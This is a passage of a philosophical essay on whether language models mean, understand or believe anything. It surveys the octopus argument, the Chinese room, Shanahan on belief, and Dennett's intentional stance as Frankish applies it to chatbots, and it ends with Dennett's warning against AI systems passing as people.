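Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition because they think Bender and Koller simply assume that a word gets its meaning from reference, the link between the word and the things it stands for. "Justice" has no object to point to, and no one has seen an aphid-sized accordion, yet people understand both expressions. Reference doesn't explain words for ordinary things much better. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make one larger than a house for very big parcels. Hardly anyone considered these cases when learning the term, but people would recognise them as stamps because you pay for them and attach them to a parcel to have it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to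 others, as the concept of a stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery.

Text contains much evidence about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning them to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, since people's concepts produced the text just as gravity produced the movements. On this account, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut". It doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but people's word "water" had meaning even before they knew that water was H₂O.

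Piantadosi and Hill accept that O couldn't pick out a coconut, and Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning. The two sides disagree about whether an incomplete meaning is a meaning. Conceptual role theory also sets a fairly high standard. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory has traditionally required sensitivity to inferences and to the ways concepts combine. A model that merely associates "stamp" with "letter" meets little of this standard. It would meet more if it could work out what will probably happen to a letter without a stamp. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Ellie Pavlick would settle such questions by studying models' representations, not by thought experiment alone.

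Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a speaker needs any contact with the thing referred to. Suppose Luke's only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence claiming that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. If Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is wrong. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing about anybody. Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

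A model's training text also has a history of this kind. The people who wrote it used words to refer to things, and the model's words may inherit that reference. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. A speaker might also need to intend, at least implicitly as a child does, to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's words can't mean anything without the right intentions behind them. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. So her intention must help determine which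 kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same is true of all language, because any set of sounds or marks could have countless interpretations, and speakers' attitudes have to select one. They think that borrowing a name's reference from other speakers also takes an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke remarked that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

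According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has at most implicit beliefs about tokens, so nothing determines how its output should be interpreted. Some of their evidence is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text concerns mammals or cricket. That is true of the vector the model first looks up, but van Dijk and colleagues cite evidence that the vectors it computes next depend on the context, so a model could distinguish the two meanings internally. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, and a model could seemingly have those. They can answer that its representations still concern only words, but their argument then depends on the one about form.

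Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have shown only that a model's words refer. This doesn't show that the model understands them, since the words in an atlas refer to places like Burundi and the atlas understands nothing.

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, Alice may still be able to learn geography from a chatbot. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but he compares using it to a game of make-believe. When someone says Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, listeners imagine Italy as a boot and learn where a real town is. Alice can likewise treat the chatbot's output as speech and learn where Burundi is. Mallory thinks Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted privacy with ELIZA, need not have been deluded, since people can respond strongly to things they only imagine.

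### The Chinese room

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to make a mistake eventually. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle had argued that even a machine that never made one would understand nothing. His main example was a kind of program, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about stories. If a story described a man who got a burned hamburger in a restaurant and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though this wasn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

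In "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle imagines that he is alone in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses an English rule book to choose which characters to send back, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and questions about it, but the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He doesn't understand the story or the questions, though he would if they were in English.

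In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If following the program doesn't give him an understanding of Chinese, he argues, it doesn't give a computer one. He later stated the argument as three premises: programs manipulate symbols by their form, minds have contents because thoughts are about things, and manipulating symbols by their form is not sufficient for having contents. He concluded that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He held that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a program simulating a brain lacks those powers, just as a simulated storm can't get anyone wet.

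According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as Alice understands English although no single neuron in her head does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the steps in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If someone insisted that he now contained two subsystems, he would reply that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

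This answer is less decisive than it looks. The man's ignorance proves that he doesn't understand Chinese, but it proves that the system he has memorised doesn't understand it only if he must share whatever the system understands. He might not, since people have no access to much of what their own brains do. Daniel Dennett called the story an intuition pump because it encourages a conclusion while hiding how much memory and knowledge of the world such a conversation would require. If the man ran a language model with a trillion weights by hand, doing one multiplication for each weight at a rate of one per second, he would need about 32,000 years to produce a single token. Intuitions about somebody shuffling papers may not be reliable for a process of that size. But size alone doesn't explain understanding, and a defender of Searle can fairly ask for an explanation.

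Searle also considered putting the program in a robot. Some of the characters he receives would come from a camera, and some of those he sends out would move the robot's arms, but he wouldn't know this. He thought this made no difference, because he would still receive only characters. If he was right, giving a language model a camera and tools won't make it understand anything.

### Knowing the fact and knowing the next word

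Shanahan also doubts that simple chatbots have knowledge, but he doesn't base this on a claim about all programs. He allows that a bare language model might be said to know which words tend to follow others. But he distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a model may know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but it makes no sense to ask whether it knows that twinkle twinkle little, because there is no such fact.

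This shows that the two kinds of knowledge are different, but not that a model has only one of them. Alice knows both where Burundi is and how the sentence is likely to end, and a model might have learned the fact while learning to predict the words. Shanahan considers this possibility and accepts that a model encodes knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But he means this in the sense that Wikipedia contains knowledge, and if Alice said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, she would be speaking figuratively.

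Shanahan also argues that a believer must be able to tell truth from falsehood, and so to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from a world it shares with others. Bob can look at a map, ask somebody or argue the point. A bare model can't do any of this, whatever mechanisms training has produced inside it, and a simple chatbot adds only the ability to take turns, so he concludes that neither has beliefs in the full sense. He finds reasoning harder to rule out, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without inspecting any squirgles.

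Shanahan requires a general ability to check beliefs, not that each one be checked in person, so Alice can have beliefs about central Africa even though she may never have been there. Izzy, a character invented by Mandelkern and Linzen, makes it hard to say how much of that ability is enough. He has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and sends his messages. If he writes "Get me out of here!", few people would doubt that he believes there is somewhere else to be. Shanahan could reply that Izzy can question the people at the other end and learn from their answers. But a chatbot that changes its answer when Alice corrects it has a little of that ability too.

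In 2024 Shanahan clarified his position because some readers had taken him for a reductionist who thought a chatbot was *just* a next-token predictor and so could never have beliefs. He rejected that view and regretted some of his wording. Following the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, he prefers to ask how people should use the word "belief" rather than what belief ultimately is. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for what they say, even where it would be if a person said the same thing.

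Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally in situations such as one person wondering whether a pot across the room is full of water and another walking over, looking in and reporting back. A bare model is furthest from this situation, since it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot is closer because it at least behaves. Systems that take in images are closer still, followed by systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and then by systems with a body, either a robot or an avatar in a simulated world. The closer a system gets, the less one needs to qualify talk of its beliefs, though Shanahan doesn't say where the qualifications become unnecessary.

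### What the agents of 2026 can check

The agents of 2026, which can read images and use tools, are well above the simple chatbot on this ladder. Suppose Alice asks one whether the road from Rwanda into Burundi is open. It finds an old page listing the road as open and a newer notice of its closure, and tells her the road is closed. Or suppose it writes a program to plan her route, gets an error when it runs the program and corrects the code. In each case the agent acts, gets a result that its developers didn't supply and changes its output accordingly, which is much of what happens with the pot.

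Shanahan anticipated systems that consult Wikipedia, and he agreed that they make talk of belief more compelling. He added that when Alice looks something up, she does more than update a model of word sequences in her head, because she is a language-using animal who shares a world with others. This difference between Alice and such a system is real, but it doesn't explain why the system's check doesn't count as a check.

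With images, the answer varies from system to system. Shanahan worried that a model might learn only which words tend to accompany which pictures, and so might say "dog" because the photograph shows a kennel. Researchers can test for this by removing the kennel or the dog from the photograph. An agent can tell Alice about the pot if she points her phone's camera into it, but it relies on her to walk over to the pot.

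An agent's discoveries still don't usually change its model's weights, so unless it saved a note about the road, it may have to find out again when Alice asks next week. Agents also don't learn language as children do, by talking with people while they do things together. Shanahan made this point about SayCan, a system that had a robot body but whose language model had learned only from text. The model proposed steps such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge whether each step was possible.

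It is hard to see why this last difference should rule out belief. If Izzy left his chamber and began checking things for himself, nobody would cite his education as a reason to deny that he had beliefs. Shanahan remarks, in a discussion of fine-tuning, that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was produced. The lack of lasting revision seems a better reason for caution, since someone who forgot every correction by the next morning would have an odd sort of belief.

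### An obstacle in principle or a missing part

Searle, Shanahan, and Bender and Koller all refuse to infer understanding from fluent output, and all ask what connects words to the things they are about. But they would disagree about a robot that could fetch things. Suppose Alice asks it for a coconut, and it finds one in a pile of fruit and brings it to her. Another time it brings a mango, she complains, and it does better from then on. Bender and Koller could say that the robot's training had supplied what the octopus lacked, because their objection is to learning from form alone. Shanahan would use the word "belief" with fewer reservations, though he would want to know whether the robot could do more than fetch fruit. Searle would still deny that the robot understood, because its program would still receive only symbols.

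Only Searle's argument, then, would rule out understanding for anything that merely runs a program. It rests on an intuition about the man in the room that no experiment on a robot could overturn, and people who don't share the intuition have little reason to accept the conclusion. Bender and Koller also describe an obstacle in principle, but it applies to a method of training that developers no longer rely on alone. Shanahan's argument is about what a particular system can do, so a deflationist who relies on it has to look again whenever developers give chatbots a new way to find things out.

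## Dennett's intentional stance and how it applies to language models

Shanahan was happy for Alice to say that her chatbot knew where Burundi was, as a useful way of talking. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought that such a remark could also be true. On his account, something has beliefs and desires if we can predict what it does by treating it as having them, and no simpler method works nearly as well. He developed the idea from 1971 onwards, using examples such as chess computers and thermostats, and other philosophers have since applied it to chatbots.

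### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do. Suppose Alice has left a knight where the computer can capture it. If it does, she will win a rook a few moves later. She wants to know whether it will take the knight.

From the physical stance, she would use the machine's physical state and the laws of physics to trace the electrical signals through its circuits and predict the move. This would work in principle, but it is far too much work for anyone to do. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something has gone wrong. For example, anyone can predict that it won't make a move if it is unplugged or flooded.

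From the design stance, she would assume that the machine works as its designers intended. If she had a copy of the program, she could work out its move by following the instructions, including how far ahead to search and how many points to give a rook. She wouldn't need to know what the chips are made of. But Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

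Finally, Alice can take the intentional stance and treat the computer as a rational player that knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win. A good player would notice the trap, so she predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone. This prediction takes her a few seconds, but it is the riskiest of the three. It will fail if the machine breaks down or if the program doesn't look far enough ahead.

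The intentional stance rarely narrows a chess player's options to a single move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. If there are 35 legal moves, a random guess will be right about 3% of the time, while a random guess among the six sensible ones will be right up to 17% of the time. The predictor's own skill matters too. Most people who play a modern chess program can predict that they will lose, but not which moves the program will make.

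In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the strategy works. He thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really had beliefs, because Alice would make the same calculation if she called them "Intentional whatnots". He also imagined visiting a planet whose inhabitants were as unlike humans as possible, and predicting their behaviour from what they needed and could perceive. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it assumes the creatures are rational, perceive and act, but not that they share human tastes or feelings.

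Even this modest version requires more than stored information. Dennett remarks that a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it only in a weak sense. The chess computer has to possess information in the stronger sense of using it to choose a move. Shanahan compared a language model's knowledge to Wikipedia's, and Wikipedia, unlike the chess computer, does not use its information this way.

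### How an intentional prediction works

Dennett later set out the procedure in more detail. First, you decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, you predict that it will do what would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

To work out a system's beliefs, you start by assuming it believes all the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. A person who has spent an hour in a room will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself involve many true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool is usually right that he is in a bar and that there is a barstool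 in front of him.

The desires you start by attributing to the agent include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with whatever it believes will help it get them. You begin by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and lower your estimate of its rationality when it makes mistakes. In an example from Dennett's earlier paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. You can predict that the mouse will go toward the cheese without having studied mice in mazes.

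The rule for beliefs is fairly easy to apply to a chatbot, whose "experience" would be its training text and the current conversation. Desires are harder to attribute, because a chatbot doesn't need food or comfort.

A successful prediction of this kind also leaves much unexplained. If Alice says that the computer left her knight alone because it saw the trap, she takes for granted the intelligence that a psychologist or an engineer would want to explain. Dennett calls this taking out a loan of intelligence, because somebody still has to find the mechanism behind it. So we can use the stance to judge that a chatbot knows something without learning how it knows it.

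### Believers, lecterns and thermostats

By 1981 Dennett was no longer neutral about whether the computer had beliefs. In "True Believers", reprinted in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He calls this an intentional system and requires its behaviour to be predictable "reliably and voluminously", so a few lucky guesses are not enough.

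The intentional stance works on people and most other mammals, and to a lesser degree on fish, spiders and clams. Even lightning can be treated this way. An electrician told Dennett that he had protected a water pump by thinking of lightning as always wanting to find the best way to the ground but sometimes getting tricked into taking the second best. Dennett thought that anyone who tried to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did would either never finish or have to draw the line arbitrarily.

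Dennett himself raised an obvious objection: if a thing counts as a believer whenever the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, then everything is a believer. His example was the lectern at which he was speaking. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and that desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

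Dennett answers that the stance applies only when it gives us predictive power we didn't already have. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a person or a good chess computer, we often have no other practical way to predict what they will do.

Dennett also limits how much content we may ascribe. He suggests that a thermostat believes at most that some A is too F, and that it should do K if it wants the A to be more F. It is natural to say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants the boiler on, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same device, unchanged inside, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment.

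A thermostat could have richer beliefs if it had more connections to the world. Dennett imagines giving it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It might also buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, until it becomes reasonable to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett sees no single point at which this happens. The thermostat has a very undemanding representation of the world, a household robot would have a more demanding one, and people have a far more demanding one.

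The original thermostat barely satisfies the requirement of extra predictive power, since anyone who knows what it is for can predict it just as easily from the design stance. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" does. A thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

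### Why the patterns are real

If beliefs depend on which predictions are practical, they may seem to depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from physics alone. They could predict us without attributing beliefs to us, as we can with a thermostat. It would be strange if we had beliefs only from the point of view of someone less intelligent than the Martians.

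Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a fact about the world. Suppose one of them competes with a human to predict what happens after a phone call. Mrs Gardner answers a call from her husband and says, "You're coming home early? Within the hour? And bringing the boss to dinner?" She asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The human's success looks like magic to him, because he doesn't see that the husband would have found another way home if a road had been closed. Many different sets of physical movements would have led to the same dinner, and this is true whether or not anyone uses it to make a prediction.

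In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the idea of a pattern more exact. He prints six rectangles, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program drew the same five black squares in each and then added random noise, more in some than in others. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. But if only nine dots are wrong, you can state the rule ("ten black, then ten white") and list the exceptions at ten bits each, which is far shorter. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item, even if nobody ever finds that description. In the noisiest rectangle there are so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing, and the squares have disappeared.

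Beliefs and desires also give short descriptions of behaviour that have exceptions, because people forget things, contradict themselves and make mistakes. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated rule with fewer. If both make money, both have found real patterns, and there may be no fact about which pattern is the true one. Similarly, two different accounts of someone's beliefs might predict that person's behaviour equally well.

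Dennett also describes a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one rule about how many of their neighbours are on. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells could run any computer program, including one that plays chess. Someone could predict this arrangement by working out the states of a few trillion cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could just look for White's best move. The person who realised this would have discovered something about the arrangement, even though it consists of nothing but cells following the rule.

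Dennett calls his view mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is not a physical part of it, but an engineer who gets it wrong may build something that falls over. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger form of realism, in which beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Richard Rorty's view was weaker than Dennett's and located the pattern in the observer, while Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist at all. Mild realism also differs from treating beliefs as a useful fiction, because a fiction can be useful for many reasons, whereas Dennett's predictions succeed only if the patterns exist.

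Millhouse (2021) points out that it is still unclear how much realism this amounts to. He proposes a stricter criterion based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. The criterion helps with cases like the lectern, where an ingenious interpreter supplies nearly all the beliefs.

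### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any test of conversation but, in his view, be no more intelligent than a toaster. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. We could predict its answers very well by treating it as having beliefs, even though it only looks up stored conversations.

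Dennett could reply that nobody could build the table. If a conversation is 1,000 words long and there are ten sensible choices for each word, the table needs 10^1000 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Anything that manages a long conversation must therefore use a method that needs far less storage. Dennett argued similarly that the brain can't store a separate response for every situation, so it must have some compact and flexible system of representation.

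The same calculation shows that a language model can't be Block's machine. Even if each of the 100 tokens in a short reply had only two sensible options, there would be about 10^30 possible replies, and the largest models have only about 10^12 weights. They may have memorised many passages, but they can't have memorised every conversation they are able to hold. They must use a method that needs far less storage, which may or may not amount to understanding.

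Block's argument doesn't require the machine to be practical, though. Dennett said that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, and a single imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. The unity condition may not help Dennett, because thousands of separate entries would give consistent answers about the same fact, and all that unites them is that the machine seems to believe it.

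Dennett could accept that the predictions about Block's table succeed but say that they reveal the programmers' beliefs. Similarly, someone reading a letter can often guess what the next page says, but the writer has the beliefs, not the paper. This seems right about the table, since a person with beliefs chose every line. But a deflationist can say the same about chatbots and attribute the beliefs only to the people who wrote the training text. The cases differ when a chatbot correctly answers a question that nobody had thought of before, because no person chose that answer in advance. Block's example is therefore a serious problem for Dennett's definition of belief, but a weaker reason to deny that actual chatbots have beliefs.

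### Searle's thirsty lawn

John Searle thought that Dennett had blurred an obvious distinction. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares a thirsty person with a lawn that is "thirsty" because nobody has watered it for a week. The person really is in a state directed at water, while the lawn only behaves in some ways as if it were, which Searle calls as-if intentionality. He warns that if we ignore the difference, everything will turn out to have a mind, since even water flowing downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom.

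Dennett can treat the water as he treats the lectern, because we already know where the water will go and mentioning its desires adds nothing. Calling the lawn thirsty doesn't help either, because "grass needs water" predicts everything that "the lawn is thirsty" does. Dennett and Searle disagree about things whose behaviour we can't predict in a simpler way, such as a robot that finds its way to a tap through an unfamiliar house, asks for directions when it gets lost and gives up when it hears that someone has turned the water off. Dennett would say that the robot wants to reach the tap, whereas Searle would say that it behaves as if it did.

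Searle held that a state can be a genuine belief or desire, rather than an as-if one, only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Dennett deliberately kept his notion of an intentional system separate from consciousness, so the two men were partly using "belief" to mean different things. The robot's behaviour could not settle whether its beliefs were genuine, because as-if beliefs predict the same behaviour as real ones. As with the Chinese room, Searle thought this showed that behaviour was the wrong evidence to use, while Dennett thought it showed that the distinction served no purpose.

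### Frankish's conversation about Balzac

Keith Frankish, a philosopher strongly influenced by Dennett, applies Dennett's theory to chatbots in detail in *What are large language models doing?* (2024). He first distinguishes deep theories of belief from shallow ones. On a deep theory, such as Fodor's, a belief is a state inside the brain or processor that represents something and plays a part in reasoning. On a shallow theory, such as Dennett's, a belief is more like a character trait such as conscientiousness, because having one means being disposed to respond appropriately across a wide range of situations, whatever the underlying mechanism.

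Frankish adopts a shallow theory of belief partly because he thinks it matches how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. He also wants to give chatbots the benefit of the doubt, and a shallow theory makes it easier for them to qualify as having beliefs. If they still fall short on this view, the reason can't be that the definition was too demanding.

He then goes through the stances. The physical stance is impractical because nobody could predict a chatbot's reply by following electrical signals through a network with billions of weights. The design stance helps a little. We know that the developers trained the chatbot to respond appropriately, so we can predict that it will, but not what it will say. Suppose Alice is using a chatbot that works only in a language she can't read. She can still predict that its answers will be appropriate, but not what they will be. To predict them, she would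 have to know what the questions mean and treat the chatbot as though it knew too.

To illustrate this, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. It replied that Balzac had married Ewelina Hańska in 1850, in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When Frankish asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it answered that he and his bride had both been in Berdychiv. Frankish then told it that Balzac was Sally's favourite author, and that Sally wanted to visit the town where her favourite author got married. It recommended Berdychiv.

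One belief, that Balzac married in Berdychiv, predicts the gist of all these replies, but only if the chatbot also has some grasp of what a wedding is, such as that the couple normally have to be there. The stance doesn't predict the exact words, but it doesn't do that for people either. One short description replaces a list of separate answers, as in Dennett's example of the rectangles. There was noise too, as when the chatbot said in another trial that Balzac had married in Paris. Frankish acknowledges that chatbots sometimes give answers too incoherent to interpret, and a single conversation, which he calls an informal experiment, can't show how often this happens. But he thinks that a chatbot nobody could treat as having beliefs would be useless, and he concludes that chatbots have millions of beliefs.

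These beliefs may be about Balzac or about sentences. We could say that the chatbot believes only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to build answers from. Frankish suspects that the two descriptions would predict exactly the same replies and so differ only in notation. Dennett objected to crediting a thermostat with beliefs about heat because the device would work equally well in charge of a water tank. That objection is harder to apply to a chatbot. Although a chatbot that handles only text has no independent link to Ukraine, it is hard to think of another subject that would fit everything it says about weddings, towns and novelists. "True Believers" compares this constraint with code-breaking, where a longer message makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both work.

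### What a chatbot wants

Beliefs alone don't lead to action. Someone who believes that a building is on fire will run only if they want to live. Frankish therefore asks what desires could motivate a chatbot's replies, and he is much less willing to attribute desires to it than beliefs.

People usually do several things at once when they say something, and Frankish describes these using the philosopher J. L. Austin's terms. If Bob tells Alice "You should go", he performs a locutionary act by saying something meaningful and an illocutionary act by advising her. If he convinces her, he also performs a perlocutionary act. He does all this because he wants to communicate with her.

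Frankish sees no reason to think that a chatbot wants to inform, advise or comfort anyone. When we take the intentional stance, we ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. People need to survive and cooperate, so they have reasons to communicate. A chatbot has no such needs, and its model doesn't change as a result of its conversations. If it wants nothing, we can't treat its replies as intentional actions, meaning actions done for a reason, and ascribing beliefs to it doesn't help explain them.

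His solution is to compare a chatbot to a chess computer. We can't say that the computer plays for fun or to pass the time, but we can say that it wants to play chess, and that is enough to predict its moves. Similarly, he suggests, a chatbot wants to play what he calls the chat game. It receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. They should be true, relevant, clear and neither too long nor too short, as the philosopher Paul Grice said of cooperative conversation. The user can temporarily change the rules by asking for fiction or for answers in verse.

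On Frankish's account, the chatbot told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it believed this was true and relevant, and wanted to make a good move in the chat game. It wasn't trying to inform him, although he may have learned something. Making moves in this game is the only kind of intentional action that Frankish attributes to it. He describes chatbots as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires.

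Treating the chatbot as playing the chat game gives shorter and more useful predictions than saying it wants to predict the next word, which is what developers trained its model to do. Frankish allows that the second description might also capture a real pattern. But to use it to predict any of the answers about Balzac, we would have to ascribe a huge number of detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and we would gain nothing over the design stance.

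A desire to play the chat game might also be enough to predict what a person like Bob writes. But if Bob says he is thirsty, he will probably get a drink, and we need a wider range of desires to explain both what he says and what he does.

That reply causes trouble for Frankish's conclusion when applied to the agents of 2026. Suppose Alice asks an agent to book her a room in Bujumbura. It finds a hotel, learns that it is full, tries another and writes to tell her what it did. Its messages now fit together with its other actions, and "it wants to get her a room" predicts both better than "it wants to produce cooperative text". By the standard Frankish uses for Bob, the agent has at least one more desire. Frankish could answer that the agent still has no needs and that booking rooms is just another game, but Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer, which has no needs either, doesn't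 want to lose its rook.

Frankish also compares a chatbot's beliefs to what Dennett called opinions, which are bets on the truth of a sentence. Dennett's example came from Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Dennett said he would bet on that sentence in a quiz, though without much conviction. People can also act on such sentences. Someone who accepts that they should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, won't eat the crackers. Frankish thought that chatbots had the machinery for this sort of explicit reasoning but did nothing further with the results, and he compared them to a penthouse without the floors below. This description fits a chatbot that only talks, but not an agent that corrects its own code after an error.

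### Usefulness to the user

Van Dijk and colleagues defend describing language models as understanding on more openly practical grounds. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume that she wants to catch the bus and can predict that she may wave to the driver. We can't directly access her mental states, but they argue that we don't need to, because attributing them is justified by what it lets us do. They think the same can be true of chatbots. A user can explain a mistake by saying that the chatbot has confused Rwanda with Uganda, or ask how strongly it believes an answer before relying on it. For other tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars, a physical model is more useful.

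They expect scientists to be more cautious than users, because a scientific theory of language models must not only help people get answers but also fit with theories in other fields, including what neuroscientists know about mental states in the brain. So a description that is reasonable for Alice to use in her kitchen might be out of place in a laboratory. They add that they are explaining why people attribute mental states to chatbots, not recommending the practice.

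Van Dijk and colleagues draw on both Dennett and Rorty, but their view of truth is closer to Rorty's. They conclude that whether we attribute understanding depends on its value to us, not on whether mental states are actual properties of the system. Dennett thought that anyone was free to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it then succeeded was "perfectly objective". Van Dijk and colleagues' example of chatbots that imitate people who have died shows the difference. Such a chatbot may console a widow who thinks that it misses her. Her belief has value for her even if it doesn't help her predict what the chatbot will do, but Dennett's theory doesn't support a belief just because it is comforting.

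Words like "want" and "know" can also lead a user to expect too much. If Alice says her thermostat wants the room to be warm, she doesn't expect it to make plans for the winter. If she says her chatbot wants to help, she may expect it to remember her problem next week and worry about it in the meantime, since people who want to help usually do. She can avoid this by keeping only the expectations that turn out to be right. In practice that is difficult with something that talks, and a few correct intentional predictions don't guarantee that others will be correct.

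### Counterfeit people

In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, Dennett argued that companies should not be allowed to make AI systems that pass as human. He compared such systems to counterfeit money and called for severe penalties, along with something like a watermark to reveal them. He feared that people would lose the ability to trust anyone they met online, and that democracy could not survive without that trust. He also wrote that we find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly to us, and that this makes us easy to exploit.

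Dennett could invent the intentional stance and still complain that people adopt it, because he had never said that every intentional system was a person. He introduced the notion of an intentional system in 1971 partly because it leaves out so much, and he thought it "much easier to decide" whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious or morally responsible. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), he argued that a person must also be able to treat others as having beliefs and desires, communicate with them, and be conscious in a special way that includes reflecting critically on their own desires. A mouse is an intentional system but meets few of these conditions, if any.

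A chatbot can be a genuine intentional system and still be a counterfeit person, just as a counterfeit banknote is a real piece of paper. The crime is to pass the note off as money. When GPT-4.5 convinced judges in a Turing test that it was a shy young human, they were wrong about what they were talking to, even though they may have been right about many of its answers.

If Frankish is right, a user who thinks a chatbot is advising her has mistaken a move in a game for the act of someone who cares whether she takes the advice. She might then trust the chatbot more than its record justifies, and a company or a criminal could exploit that trust. Frankish reports that Dennett approved of his general approach, though Dennett died before seeing the final version.

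Dennett's theory and his warning about counterfeit people are in tension over future systems. He saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a believer, and his conditions for being a person also come in degrees. A machine might one day reflect on its own desires and keep its promises, and it would then be unclear whether it was still a counterfeit. His warning is easier to apply to a chatbot that conceals what it is. If Alice's chatbot tells her that it is a machine, it isn't posing as a person, and she can still predict its answers about central Africa as she did before.

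## The case that language models have beliefs and some understanding

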